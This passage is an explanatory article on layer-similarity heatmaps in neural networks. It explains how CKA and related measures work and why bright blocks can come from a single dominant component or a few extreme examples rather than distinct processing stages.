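# Block patterns in layer-similarity heatmaps: real stages or artifacts of measurement

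## What does a layer-similarity heatmap measure, and what is a block?

A layer-similarity heatmap shows how similar a neural network's internal states are at different depths. The network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a sequence of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that input, called its activations. The heatmap is a square grid with one row and one column for each layer. The colour of cell (i, j) shows how similar the activations at layers i and j are over a common set of inputs. Bright squares, called blocks, often appear along the diagonal where a run of consecutive layers all resemble one another. Several recent papers interpret blocks as stages of processing, with each run of layers doing a different job. Whether a block supports that interpretation depends first on what the similarity score measures.

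### From activations to a grid

To build the grid, researchers run n examples through the network and save the activations at every layer. A layer with p dimensions yields a table of n rows and p columns, called the layer's representation. In work on language models, a row is often a token (a word or a piece of one) instead of a whole example. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), for instance, uses one row for every token position in its evaluation text. In image networks, a layer's activations for one picture form their own grid, which researchers usually flatten into a single row.

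Researchers choose what to count as a layer. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, recorded every intermediate result in their image networks, so their maps have many more rows than the networks' stated depth. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses 11 recording sites inside each transformer layer. This choice can change the map's appearance considerably, as the checkerboard pattern below shows.

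The next step is to compare every pair of representations. This is difficult because dimension 5 of one layer has no obvious counterpart in another layer, which may not even have the same number of dimensions. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they tried to match the units of a computational model to the channels of a brain recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, described it as a complication for the whole field. Comparing relations among the examples avoids the problem. Two layers count as similar if the same examples are close together or far apart in both, even if their individual dimensions don't match.

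### Gram matrices, HSIC and CKA

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the most common way of doing this for neural networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for the purpose. Let X be the representation at one layer and Y the representation at another, with the same n examples in the same order. The Gram matrix of the first layer is

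$$K = XX^{\top},$$

an n × n table whose entry (a, b) is the dot product between the activations of example a and those of example b. The second layer has its own Gram matrix, $L = YY^{\top}$. Both tables are n × n however wide the layers are, which is why CKA can compare layers of different width.

Centring comes next. It subtracts from each dimension its average over the examples, so that only differences between examples count. On the Gram matrix the same operation reads $HKH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, and it makes every row and column sum to zero. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, then measures the overlap of the two centred tables:

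$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

In plain steps: multiply the entries in matching positions of the two centred tables, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². HSIC grows when the activations grow, so CKA normalises it. Write $h_{KL}$ for HSIC(K, L), the overlap of the two layers, and $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ for the overlap of each layer with itself. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}}.$$

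The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a single long vector. The plain estimate of HSIC used here is biased when there are few examples, and Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with an unbiased one, which gives debiased CKA.

CKA computed with dot products, as above, is called linear CKA. Other versions replace the dot product with a different kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two examples. The usual alternative is the RBF kernel, which decreases with the distance between examples and so can give more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

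### A worked example

Take three examples and two layers with two dimensions each.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (3, 1) | (7, 0) |
| Example 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Example 3 | (2, 4) | (4, 3) |

The averages are (2, 2) for layer 1 and (4, 1) for layer 2. Subtracting them leaves (1, −1), (−1, −1), (0, 2) at layer 1 and (3, −1), (−3, −1), (0, 2) at layer 2. The centred Gram matrices are

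$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -8 & -2\\ -8 & 10 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 72. Dividing by (3 − 1)² = 4 gives HSIC(K, L) = 18. The same steps give HSIC(K, K) = 10 and HSIC(L, L) = 90, so CKA = 18 / √(10 × 90) = 18 / 30 = 0.60.

The centred activations of layer 2 are those of layer 1 with the first dimension stretched by a factor of three and the second unchanged. The stretch neither adds nor removes information, but it alone lowers CKA from 1 to 0.60.

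The reason has to do with principal components. The first principal component of a representation is the direction along which the examples vary most; the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. At layer 1 the first principal component is the second dimension, with three quarters of the total variance. At layer 2 it is the first dimension, again with three quarters. The stretch changed which direction dominates. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA depends on exactly this, by rewriting it as

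$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, c_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \;\sum_j b_j^2}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the amount of variation along the i-th principal component of X, and $b_j$ is the amount along the j-th principal component of Y. $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between the examples' positions along those two components. Each pair of components contributes its squared correlation, weighted by $a_i$ and $b_j$. Two layers therefore share a component when the examples are arranged along it in the same way, even if it points in different directions in the two activation spaces.

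### What CKA ignores, and why

CKA is unaffected by rotating or reflecting a representation, multiplying all of it by a positive number, or adding the same vector to every row, but stretching a single direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties deliberately, for reasons that matter when interpreting blocks.

Reshuffling the neurons is one kind of rotation, and the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. In simple linear cases, rotating the inputs also doesn't change the course of training. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, provide another reason to disregard rotations. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The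 paper points out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behavior.

Stretching is more contentious. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear transformation, including stretches, because the next layer's weights can undo any of them. By that standard, the two layers in the worked example are identical. Kornblith and colleagues had two replies. The first is a theorem that a measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every full-rank representation when the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are examples. Many layers are that wide, so the measure could not distinguish between their full-rank representations.

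The second reply is that the large directions are meaningful. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components, and distances between examples, which depend mostly on those components, have proved useful in applications such as style transfer. A measure unaffected by stretching would not distinguish two networks that agree only in their largest components from two that agree only in their smallest.

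To test the choice, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and, for each layer in one copy, used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and mean canonical correlation, one of the stretch-blind measures, 1.4%. In transformers the gap was much smaller, and every measure did reasonably well. These results are good evidence that CKA can match layers across networks, but weaker evidence about blocks, because a measure can rank the right layer first and still give high scores to a whole run of layers. Giving large components more weight is sensible, but it also means that a small part of what the layers contain can make a heatmap bright.

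### Cosine similarity and RSA

Some heatmaps use other measures, so their cells mean something different. Cosine similarity between layers i and j is the cosine of the angle between an example's (or token's) activation vectors at the two layers, averaged over examples. Its usual form does not centre the activations. The measure requires layers of equal width whose dimensions correspond, as they do in the residual stream of a single transformer. A variant first rotates one layer's representation to fit the other's as closely as possible.

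Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience. RSA builds a table for each of two systems, listing the dissimilarity between every pair of examples, and then compares the tables. CKA does something close to this. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA typically differs in using distances instead of dot products and in not centring the tables. Only the centring matters, because RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centred tables, and a cosine to compare them gives exactly the same number as linear CKA. Without centring, RSA can overstate similarity. Williams constructs two sets of three points in the plane for which CKA is 0 and uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest value uncentred RSA can take for three points in a plane.

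The two layers of the worked example show how far the measures can part:

| Measure | As given | Layer 2 turned by 90° | Layer 2 multiplied by 10 | Averages subtracted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| RSA, squared distances, cosine of the tables | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| RSA, distances, rank correlation of the tables | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

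The last row is correct, though it looks absurd. Examples 1 and 2 are the closest pair at layer 1 and the most distant pair at layer 2, and three examples give only three pairs to rank. Real data sets will not produce such extreme results, but a value of 0.8 in a cosine heatmap still means something different from a value of 0.8 in a CKA heatmap.

### Bands, checkerboards and blocks

The most common pattern is a diagonal band, in which each layer resembles its neighbours and the similarity fades with distance. The residual stream makes this pattern likely, since each layer adds its output to the representation it receives. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such a band in a language model that generates text by filling in masked positions over several steps. The band appears under both cosine similarity and linear CKA, so in this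 model it does not depend on which of the two measures is used.

A checkerboard comes from the choice of recording sites. Kornblith and colleagues found a fine grid in their map of a ResNet, an image network in which shortcut connections add the input of a small group of layers back to the group's output. Activations recorded just after such an addition resembled one another, while activations from inside the groups did not. The map's colours alternate because the two kinds of site alternate. When they mapped each kind of site separately, they found a coarser pattern in which layers working at the same image resolution were more alike than layers at different resolutions.

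A block is a run of consecutive layers that are all highly similar to one another. The cells that separate it from a band are the far corners of the square, where the first layer of the run meets the last. High similarity between neighbours does not guarantee bright corners. Because CKA is the cosine of an angle, small changes can add up: a CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and ten such steps in a consistent direction would turn the Gram matrix by 81 degrees, for a CKA of about 0.16 between the two ends. A true block means that the changes inside it either stay tiny or cancel out. (The word has a second use in this literature, for the repeated units of an architecture, as in "residual block" or "transformer block". A bright square need not coincide with any of these.)

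There is no standard threshold for how bright a square must be to count as a block, and most authors judge by eye. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) measures the distance between each layer's row of CKA values and the next layer's row, and treats large peaks in that distance as "compartment boundaries". This score locates edges but doesn't describe what lies on either side of them.

### From block to stage

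A stage is a run of layers that does a different kind of computation from the layers before and after it. Some papers infer stages from blocks. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) shows two blocks in a linear CKA map of a 12-layer masked diffusion model. Similarity averages 0.808 within layers 1–5 and 0.998 within layers 6–12, and it drops sharply between layers 5 and 6. The paper calls this a "two-stage structure" and cites it as support for replacing the later layers with a single shared unit. *CAST* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It uses a map with an RBF kernel to divide a transformer's layers into feature extraction, compression and specialisation, and it treats the edges of the blocks as confirmation of "fundamentally different computational operations".

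But CKA compares representations, while a stage is defined by the operations its layers perform. If layers 6 and 12 have nearly the same representation, the layers between them changed little of what CKA weighs heavily. Those layers may all be doing the same thing, several different things on a small scale, or almost nothing. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that many layers were doing almost nothing in a network they made by repeating the layers of an image network eight times. More than half of the resulting network closely resembled its last layer, and simple classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through. They called the extra depth pathological and did not describe the bright region on the heatmap as a stage. A stage could also exist without a block, because layers that repeat one operation could each change the representation a great deal.

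Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, that similar representations and similar function do not always occur together. *Unraveling Syntax* notes that CKA does not identify which features two layers share.

A block has at least three possible explanations. The layers may belong to one stage. They may share one very large component, such as a dominant first principal component, that makes up most of the sum in the CKA formula while the rest of the representation changes from layer to layer. Or the measure may inflate the similarity.

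People call a block an artifact in either of the last two cases, which is confusing because the cases need different remedies. An inflated score comes from the estimator and should shrink with more examples or a debiased estimator, even though the network stays the same. A dominant component is a real property of the activations. It remains even with unlimited data and a perfect estimator, and the CKA score that reflects it is accurate. The mistake in that case is in how the score is interpreted, and finding it requires examining what the layers share and what each one does. Both problems can occur in one map, since a small sample can further inflate scores that a large component has already raised.

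## How can one shared direction or one example make two layers look alike?

Two layers can score highly on linear CKA even when most of what they contain is unrelated. The score weights principal components by their variance, so one large component that both layers share can outweigh all the others. A single extreme example can create such a component.

### Why the largest component decides the score

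The formula that Kornblith and colleagues derived, known as the spectral form of CKA, is easier to work with in shares of variance. CKA ignores the overall size of a representation, so the change makes no difference to the result. Let $p_i$ be the share of the first layer's variance that lies along its i-th principal component, $q_j$ the share of the second layer's variance along its j-th, and $c_{ij}$ the correlation between the examples' positions along the two. Then

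$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, c_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}.$$

A component that accounts for a share p of the variance in both layers adds p² to CKA's numerator. One component with half the variance adds 0.25, while a hundred components with 0.5% each, which also hold half the variance, add only 0.0025 in total. Because variance is the square of the examples' spread along a direction, each contribution grows with the fourth power of that spread. A direction with ten times the spread of another adds 10,000 times as much. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, attribute CKA's insensitivity to smaller components to this fourth power.

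Suppose that two layers share their first component exactly and have nothing else in common. The component holds a share s of the variance in each layer, and the rest spreads evenly over 100 other directions, which have no correlation with anything in the other layer. Only one pair of components contributes to the numerator, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2/100}.$$

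With s = 0.5 this is 0.25 / 0.2525, or about 0.99. With s = 0.2 it is 0.04 / 0.0464, or about 0.86. In the second case, a linear regression from one layer to the other would explain only 20% of the variance, because the other 80% in each layer is unrelated to the other layer.

The result depends on how thinly the unrelated variance spreads:

| Share held by the common component | Rest over 10 directions | Rest over 100 directions | Rest over 1,000 directions |
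|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

The example assumes that the shared component has the same share of the variance in both layers and that the examples' positions along it match perfectly. It also assumes that the other directions have exactly zero correlation across layers, which is possible only with at least 202 examples. The most important assumption is that the remaining variance is spread evenly, because variances in real networks usually fall off gradually. If a second, unrelated component held 30% of the variance in each layer, next to a shared one with 50%, CKA would drop from 0.99 to 0.73. A large shared component can therefore push the score close to 1 only when no unrelated component is of similar size.

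The same arithmetic produces a block when ten consecutive layers all carry the shared component with a 20% share and everything else changes completely from each layer to the next. Every cell in the ten-by-ten square has a value of at least 0.86, including the far corners. If the share varies between layers, each cell is the geometric mean of the values for its two layers, for example 0.92 for shares of 50% and 20%. Unlike in a diagonal band, the similarity does not fade with distance, because CKA gives heavy weight to the shared component, which is the same in all ten layers.

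Normalized Bures similarity (NBS), a close relative of CKA, reacts less strongly because its weights grow with variance instead of with its square. In the worked example, NBS equals s, so it gives 0.50 and 0.20 where CKA gives 0.99 and 0.86. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the general result that when one component changes, CKA responds in proportion to the square of that component's variance, and NBS in proportion to the variance itself.

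### How much can disappear before CKA falls?

A direct way to test this weighting is to delete the smallest components of a representation and compare what is left with the original. From the spectral form, the CKA between the two is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} p_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} p_i^2}}.$$

In the worked example with s = 0.2, deleting all 100 small components removes 80% of the variance, but the CKA with the original representation is still 0.93.

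Ding and colleagues ran the test on BERT base, a 12-layer language model with 768 dimensions per layer. For each measure, their threshold for a detectable difference was the average distance between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the components that remained. In the last layer, they had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA distance exceeded the threshold. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

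Two other measures crossed their thresholds earlier. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other and measures the remaining gap, crossed its threshold at about 85% of components, when the probe was at 70%. Projection-weighted canonical correlation (PWCCA) crossed its threshold at about 55%, when the probe was at 75%.

*Normalized Space Alignment* (Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh, 2024) repeated the test on the first and last layers of ResNet-18, a small image network, trained on the CIFAR-10 image set. CKA's threshold averaged 99% of components, compared with 96% for a measure based on topology and 90.25% for the paper's proposed measure.

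These percentages are shares of components, not of variance. The experimenters deleted the smallest components first, so 97% of the components may hold far less than 97% of the variance. The thresholds also depend on the distance each measure gives between two networks with different random starts. Both models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large language model. The probe result matters most because it shows that components with little effect on CKA can hold information that a classifier uses.

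Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to electrode recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates. They also tested how well a classifier could read the task variables, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or motion, from the artificial data. When they maximised CKA, the noise took on the largest component of the recordings first and acquired smaller ones only at very high scores. On one of the five datasets, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. In a simplified version with two components, both appeared together when their variances were about equal, but CKA was insensitive to the smaller one when they were not. These experiments compare artificial data with brain recordings rather than layers with layers, but they use the same formula.

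### How one example becomes a shared direction

A large principal component can come from a single example rather than from something all the examples share. If one example has a far longer activation vector than the others, the first principal component points towards that example. The extreme example sits at one end of this component, and all the others cluster near the other end.

If the same example is extreme in a second layer, that layer's first component also mainly separates it from the other examples. The examples' positions along the two layers' first components then correlate almost perfectly, so CKA counts the component as shared.

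A single example must be much longer than the rest to make two otherwise unrelated layers look alike. Suppose that all but one of 10,000 examples have length 1 after centring and are spread evenly over 100 directions that are unrelated between the two layers. If the remaining example has length R, it contributes R² to a total squared length of roughly R² + 10,000. At 50 times the ordinary length, it accounts for 20% of the variance, and CKA is about 0.86. At 100 times, it accounts for half, and CKA is about 0.99. With 1,000 examples, lengths of 16 and 32 give about the same results. Removing that example would bring CKA close to zero. Such examples, called dominant datapoints, occur in trained image networks, and language models have a counterpart in the massive activations of a few tokens.

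### When only one layer has the large component

A dominant component can also lower a score. Suppose two layers agree perfectly on 100 equally large directions, but the second layer has one additional component that holds half of its variance. Their CKA is about 0.10, although the second layer contains everything the first does. If both layers have the large component and agree on nothing else, they score 0.99. A dominant example that appears at layer 5 and vanishes after layer 20 could therefore produce both the bright square and its sharp edges, even if the other examples changed gradually throughout.

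Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result of this type. They start from a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, a subset S of the examples stays where it was, and all the others move a distance c in one fixed direction. As c grows without limit, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}.$$

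Here ρ is the fraction of examples that don't move, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average position in X, and $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length over all examples. The participation ratio, PR(X), is an effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and the full number of dimensions when the variance is spread evenly across them.

When the gap between the two groups is huge, nearly all the variation in the copy is the difference between examples that moved and examples that did not. In the limit, CKA depends only on how strongly X already separated those two groups, so the direction of the move has no effect. If the groups' averages were close together in X, the score is low, whatever else the two representations share.

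To get the case of one outlier, let S contain a single example. After centring, moving everything else away from that example is the same as moving the example away from everything else. For an example of average length, the limit becomes √PR(X) / (n − 1). With 10,000 examples and an effective dimension of 100, that is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 examples have not moved relative to one another.

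Davari and colleagues also tested moves of finite size. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and slid one cube away from the other. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, even though all distances within each cube stayed the same. The theorem's limit for this arrangement is about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel fell as well, except with a very narrow kernel that responds only to close neighbours. But in the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, that kernel found the right layer only 80.6% of the time, far less often than linear CKA.

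A further test used the last hidden layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training pictures. The experimenters moved one class of pictures in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped quickly to zero, although a single linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the pictures correctly both before and after the move. Moving just one picture also lowered CKA, but one outlier must be very extreme to outweigh ten thousand ordinary examples, and the paper acknowledges that the picture had to move a relatively long way.

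Irrelevant noise can also hide a similarity. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) considered penalising each new network for its similarity to an earlier one, so that it would solve the task in a new way. They showed that a network could lower a CKA penalty by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the others with strong noise. If the solution occupies k dimensions and there are P rows of data, CKA is then at most of order √(k/P), which is about 0.03 for 10 dimensions and 10,000 rows. A linear regression from the noisy network still recovers the old representation perfectly, so they based the penalty on that regression instead.

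*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a related proof that linear CKA can tend to zero for pairs of representations that compute the same function. It lists duplicated features as one cause of misleading scores. Copying one feature into ten neurons multiplies that feature's variance by ten without adding any information.

### Redrawing a heatmap while the behaviour stays the same

Davari and colleagues went on to change whole heatmaps by retraining networks. They took a trained network and minimised

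$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}.$$

The first term penalises departures from the original network's outputs, and the second penalises the difference between the network's CKA map and a target map the experimenters chose. They adjusted λ at every step. If accuracy on held-out pictures had dropped by more than a small tolerance, they lowered λ to protect the outputs. Otherwise, they raised it to bring the map closer to the target.

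| Network, trained on CIFAR-10 | Target heatmap | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | First and last layers alike | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Small convolutional network | All layers alike | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Small convolutional network | All layers unlike | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Vision transformer | First and last layers alike | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Vision transformer | All layers alike | 88.7% | 88.5% |
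| Vision transformer | All layers unlike | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-34, 2× width | Map of the 1× network | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34, 4× width | Map of the 1× network | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-34, 5× width | Map of the 1× network | 93.7% | 93.2% |

The experimenters could make the small network's map resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. On corrupted versions of the test pictures, average accuracy was 66.0% for the original small network and between 65.5% and 66.0% for the three altered versions in the table. The ResNet rows are the most relevant to blocks, because Nguyen and colleagues had reported blocks in wide networks. Retraining removed the block-like pattern from the wide networks' maps, and the pattern did not return when the experimenters recomputed the maps on medical images unlike the training data.

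Making all the layers of the vision transformer dissimilar lowered its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Making all the layers alike lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points in both networks where this was tested.

The altered small network also shows how retraining achieved this. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the version with all layers alike along its first two principal components. Part of one class had moved far from all the other pictures in a single direction. The training objective did not require this, but it is the kind of move the theorem describes.

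How much this experiment proves is debatable. Retraining changed the networks' weights and activations, so CKA measured a real change, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that similar outputs do not require similar representations. But the experiment does show that a network's task performance doesn't determine its heatmap, since networks with nearly the same accuracy can produce maps with or without a bright square.

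### Is variance a fair weight?

Defenders of CKA can reply that large components should get more weight because they recur across random starts. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the layer just before the output, which has 64 dimensions, two networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of picture classes in CIFAR-10. The dominant components in that layer seem to hold what the network had learned to distinguish. Kornblith and colleagues also acknowledge that other weightings may suit some settings better.

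Small components, by contrast, contain much noise from the random initialization. PWCCA, which reacted soonest in the deletion test, placed the seventh layer of one BERT model further from the seventh layer of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing it closer to the other model's seventh layer than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Ding and colleagues ranked 120 BERT layers by their distance from the best one and compared the ranking with differences in probe accuracy. CKA had the highest rank correlation on both probe tasks (0.88 and 0.91), narrowly ahead of Procrustes distance (0.86 and 0.89). In the deletion test, CKA came last with 0.75, against 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for PWCCA.

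This defence is weaker for heatmaps of a single network than for comparisons between networks. The layers of one network share the same random initialization, and Ding and colleagues suggest that these layers preserve small components more easily than two separate networks do. If so, noise from initialization is less of a reason to discount those components.

CKA also has theoretical support. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) cites a result that linear CKA equals the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two representations over a range of decoding tasks. A high score therefore means that simple classifiers trained on the two layers would tend to give similar answers. But because the score is an average, it can be high even if the layers differ on the task that matters, which may depend on a small component, as sentiment did in BERT. The paper warns against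 treating CKA as a direct proxy for task equivalence and uses it only to describe overall geometry.

Finally, constructing a case where a measure fails does not show that ordinary training produces such cases. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problematic transformations "are not necessarily encountered in many applications", and they recommend using several measures together instead of abandoning CKA. But they also explain how such a transformation could occur in a network without harming its performance. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction in which the examples moved, the move does not change that layer's output.

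Weighting directions by their variance is therefore fair only when later layers use the dominant direction, which has to be checked for each network. Easy first checks are to measure the first component's share of the variance, see whether a handful of examples produce it, and redraw the heatmap without those examples.

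## Why do large image networks show blocks?

In large image networks, a small group of images can create an entire block. These images share a simple visual feature, often their background colour. Their activations are so large that they determine the first principal component of many consecutive layers.

Kornblith and colleagues saw no problems in the ResNets they mapped in 2019. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues mapped deeper and wider ResNets, found large bright squares, and traced them to a single shared component. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then identified the images responsible for that component.

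### Which networks have blocks

Both studies used ResNets with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard number of channels per layer. The layers form three equal sections, each at a lower image resolution than the one before. The researchers trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. In 2022 they added Patch Camelyon, which contains microscope images of tissue. They trained each architecture ten times from different random seeds and computed the heatmaps on the full test set. Because they used a debiased estimator, a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain what they found.

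Small networks produced the checkerboard pattern that ResNets usually show. As depth or width increased, a large block appeared, mostly in the last two sections. Its size and position varied between seeds, but it was there in every run. The shortcut connections of a ResNet would be an obvious suspect, but wide networks without shortcuts also had blocks. (Deep networks without them perform too poorly for a fair test.)

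Next, Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and reduced the training data, with the same number of images in each class. Narrower and shallower networks now developed blocks too, so the size at which blocks appear depends on the amount of training data. On CIFAR-100, networks of standard width needed more depth before a block appeared, so the researchers added versions with 218 and 224 layers. On Patch Camelyon, 80 layers were enough.

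A network can have a block and still train successfully. On CIFAR-10, a 38-layer network ten times the standard width has a clear block and reaches 95.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for the standard-width version, which has no block. Adding depth helped much less, raising accuracy from 94.2% at 56 layers to 94.4% at 164.

### One component across many layers

Linear CKA weights principal components by their variance, so Nguyen and colleagues looked at the largest one. This first component accounted for a large part of the variance, often most of it, in layers inside a block, but not in layers outside the block or in networks without one. Among networks with the same architecture but different seeds, its share was higher in those that had a block.

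For every pair of layers, they then listed the examples' positions along each layer's first principal component and computed the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The resulting grid had almost the same bright square as the CKA heatmap. When they deleted the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block nearly disappeared.

In networks without blocks, the first components held only a small share of the variance, the grid of first components did not resemble the heatmap, and deleting the first component left the heatmap mostly unchanged. The block therefore depends on one large component that passes through many layers. When that component is deleted, the far corners of the square are no longer bright, so the rest of the representation must change considerably across the block.

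### Probes and deleted layers

Each layer inside a block still transforms its input nonlinearly. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by looking at the networks' ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If these units were always active, the layers would apply a purely linear operation, but the proportion of active units was similar inside and outside the block.

However, the transformations did little to improve classification. The researchers trained a linear probe on every layer to predict the image's class. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block, but barely improved inside a block. Comparing probes from before and after the addition at each shortcut showed that the shortcuts did much to preserve the representation.

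They also deleted residual units from the trained networks one at a time, working backwards from the end of each section. Each unit has a shortcut around it, so removing its layers lets the representation pass through unchanged. Deletions from the middle section had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block, but reduced it more in networks without one. Across seeds, the size of the drop seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was. The researchers suggested that a block could reveal redundant parts of a network and help with compressing it.

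Deleting a residual unit is a mild intervention because the shortcut still passes on the unit's input. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) tried a harsher intervention on VGG-19, an image network without shortcuts. Probe accuracy levels off early, at about the seventh layer, but performance fell sharply when they reset the later layers' weights to their values before training. One likely reason resetting did more damage than deletion is that a reset layer transforms its input with untrained weights instead of passing it on. Layers that add little to probe accuracy may still need trained weights to preserve the information they receive.

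### Different seeds, different blocks

Nguyen and colleagues next computed CKA between networks that differed only in their random seed. Layers outside the blocks were fairly similar across networks, but layers inside them were highly dissimilar. Each training run produced a different dominant component, which was puzzling because a component that carries most of the variance in dozens of layers ought to reflect something important about the data. The component might have been a sign of overfitting to random details of training.

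The low scores between seeds probably overstate the difference, because dominant components distort CKA. Suppose two networks each have a first component with half the variance, and these components are unrelated. The networks agree perfectly on the other half, which is spread evenly over 100 directions. Their CKA would be about 0.01. Low similarity between two blocks therefore shows that their dominant components differ, but is weak evidence about everything else the layers contain.

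### The images behind the component

To find out what the component represented, Nguyen and colleagues measured each test image's position along it. In networks with a block, the images fell into two groups. Most had small values, but a few, the dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images dominated throughout the block, for example at both layer 250 and layer 500 of a ResNet-164 (the layer count includes every intermediate result). Networks without a block had a single group of values, and the images with the highest values differed from layer to layer.

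The dominant images shared visible features. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, they all had blue backgrounds, while in another that differed only in its seed, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, the shared feature could be a clear pink background or large dark spots. This explains why blocks differ between seeds. Each run amplifies a real regularity in the data, but not necessarily the same one.

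Inside the block, the dominant images had much longer activation vectors than a typical image, and these vectors pointed in similar directions. The length (norm) of an image's activation vector correlated strongly with the image's position along the first principal component.

A group that points the same way does not have to be nearly as extreme as a lone outlier. Suppose a fraction f of the images lies at a distance r from the others along one shared direction, and measure r in units of the ordinary images' overall spread. That direction then holds a share of the variance equal to

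$$\frac{f(1-f)\,r^2}{1+f(1-f)\,r^2}.$$

If 1% of the images belong to the group, they account for about half the variance when r = 10. If 10% belong, r = 3.3 is enough. A single image among 10,000 would need an r of about 100.

### Solid colours

Pictures with blue backgrounds may also contain similar objects, so a shared background does not prove that colour is responsible. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made images with no objects by filling the whole frame with the colour of each picture's top-left pixel.

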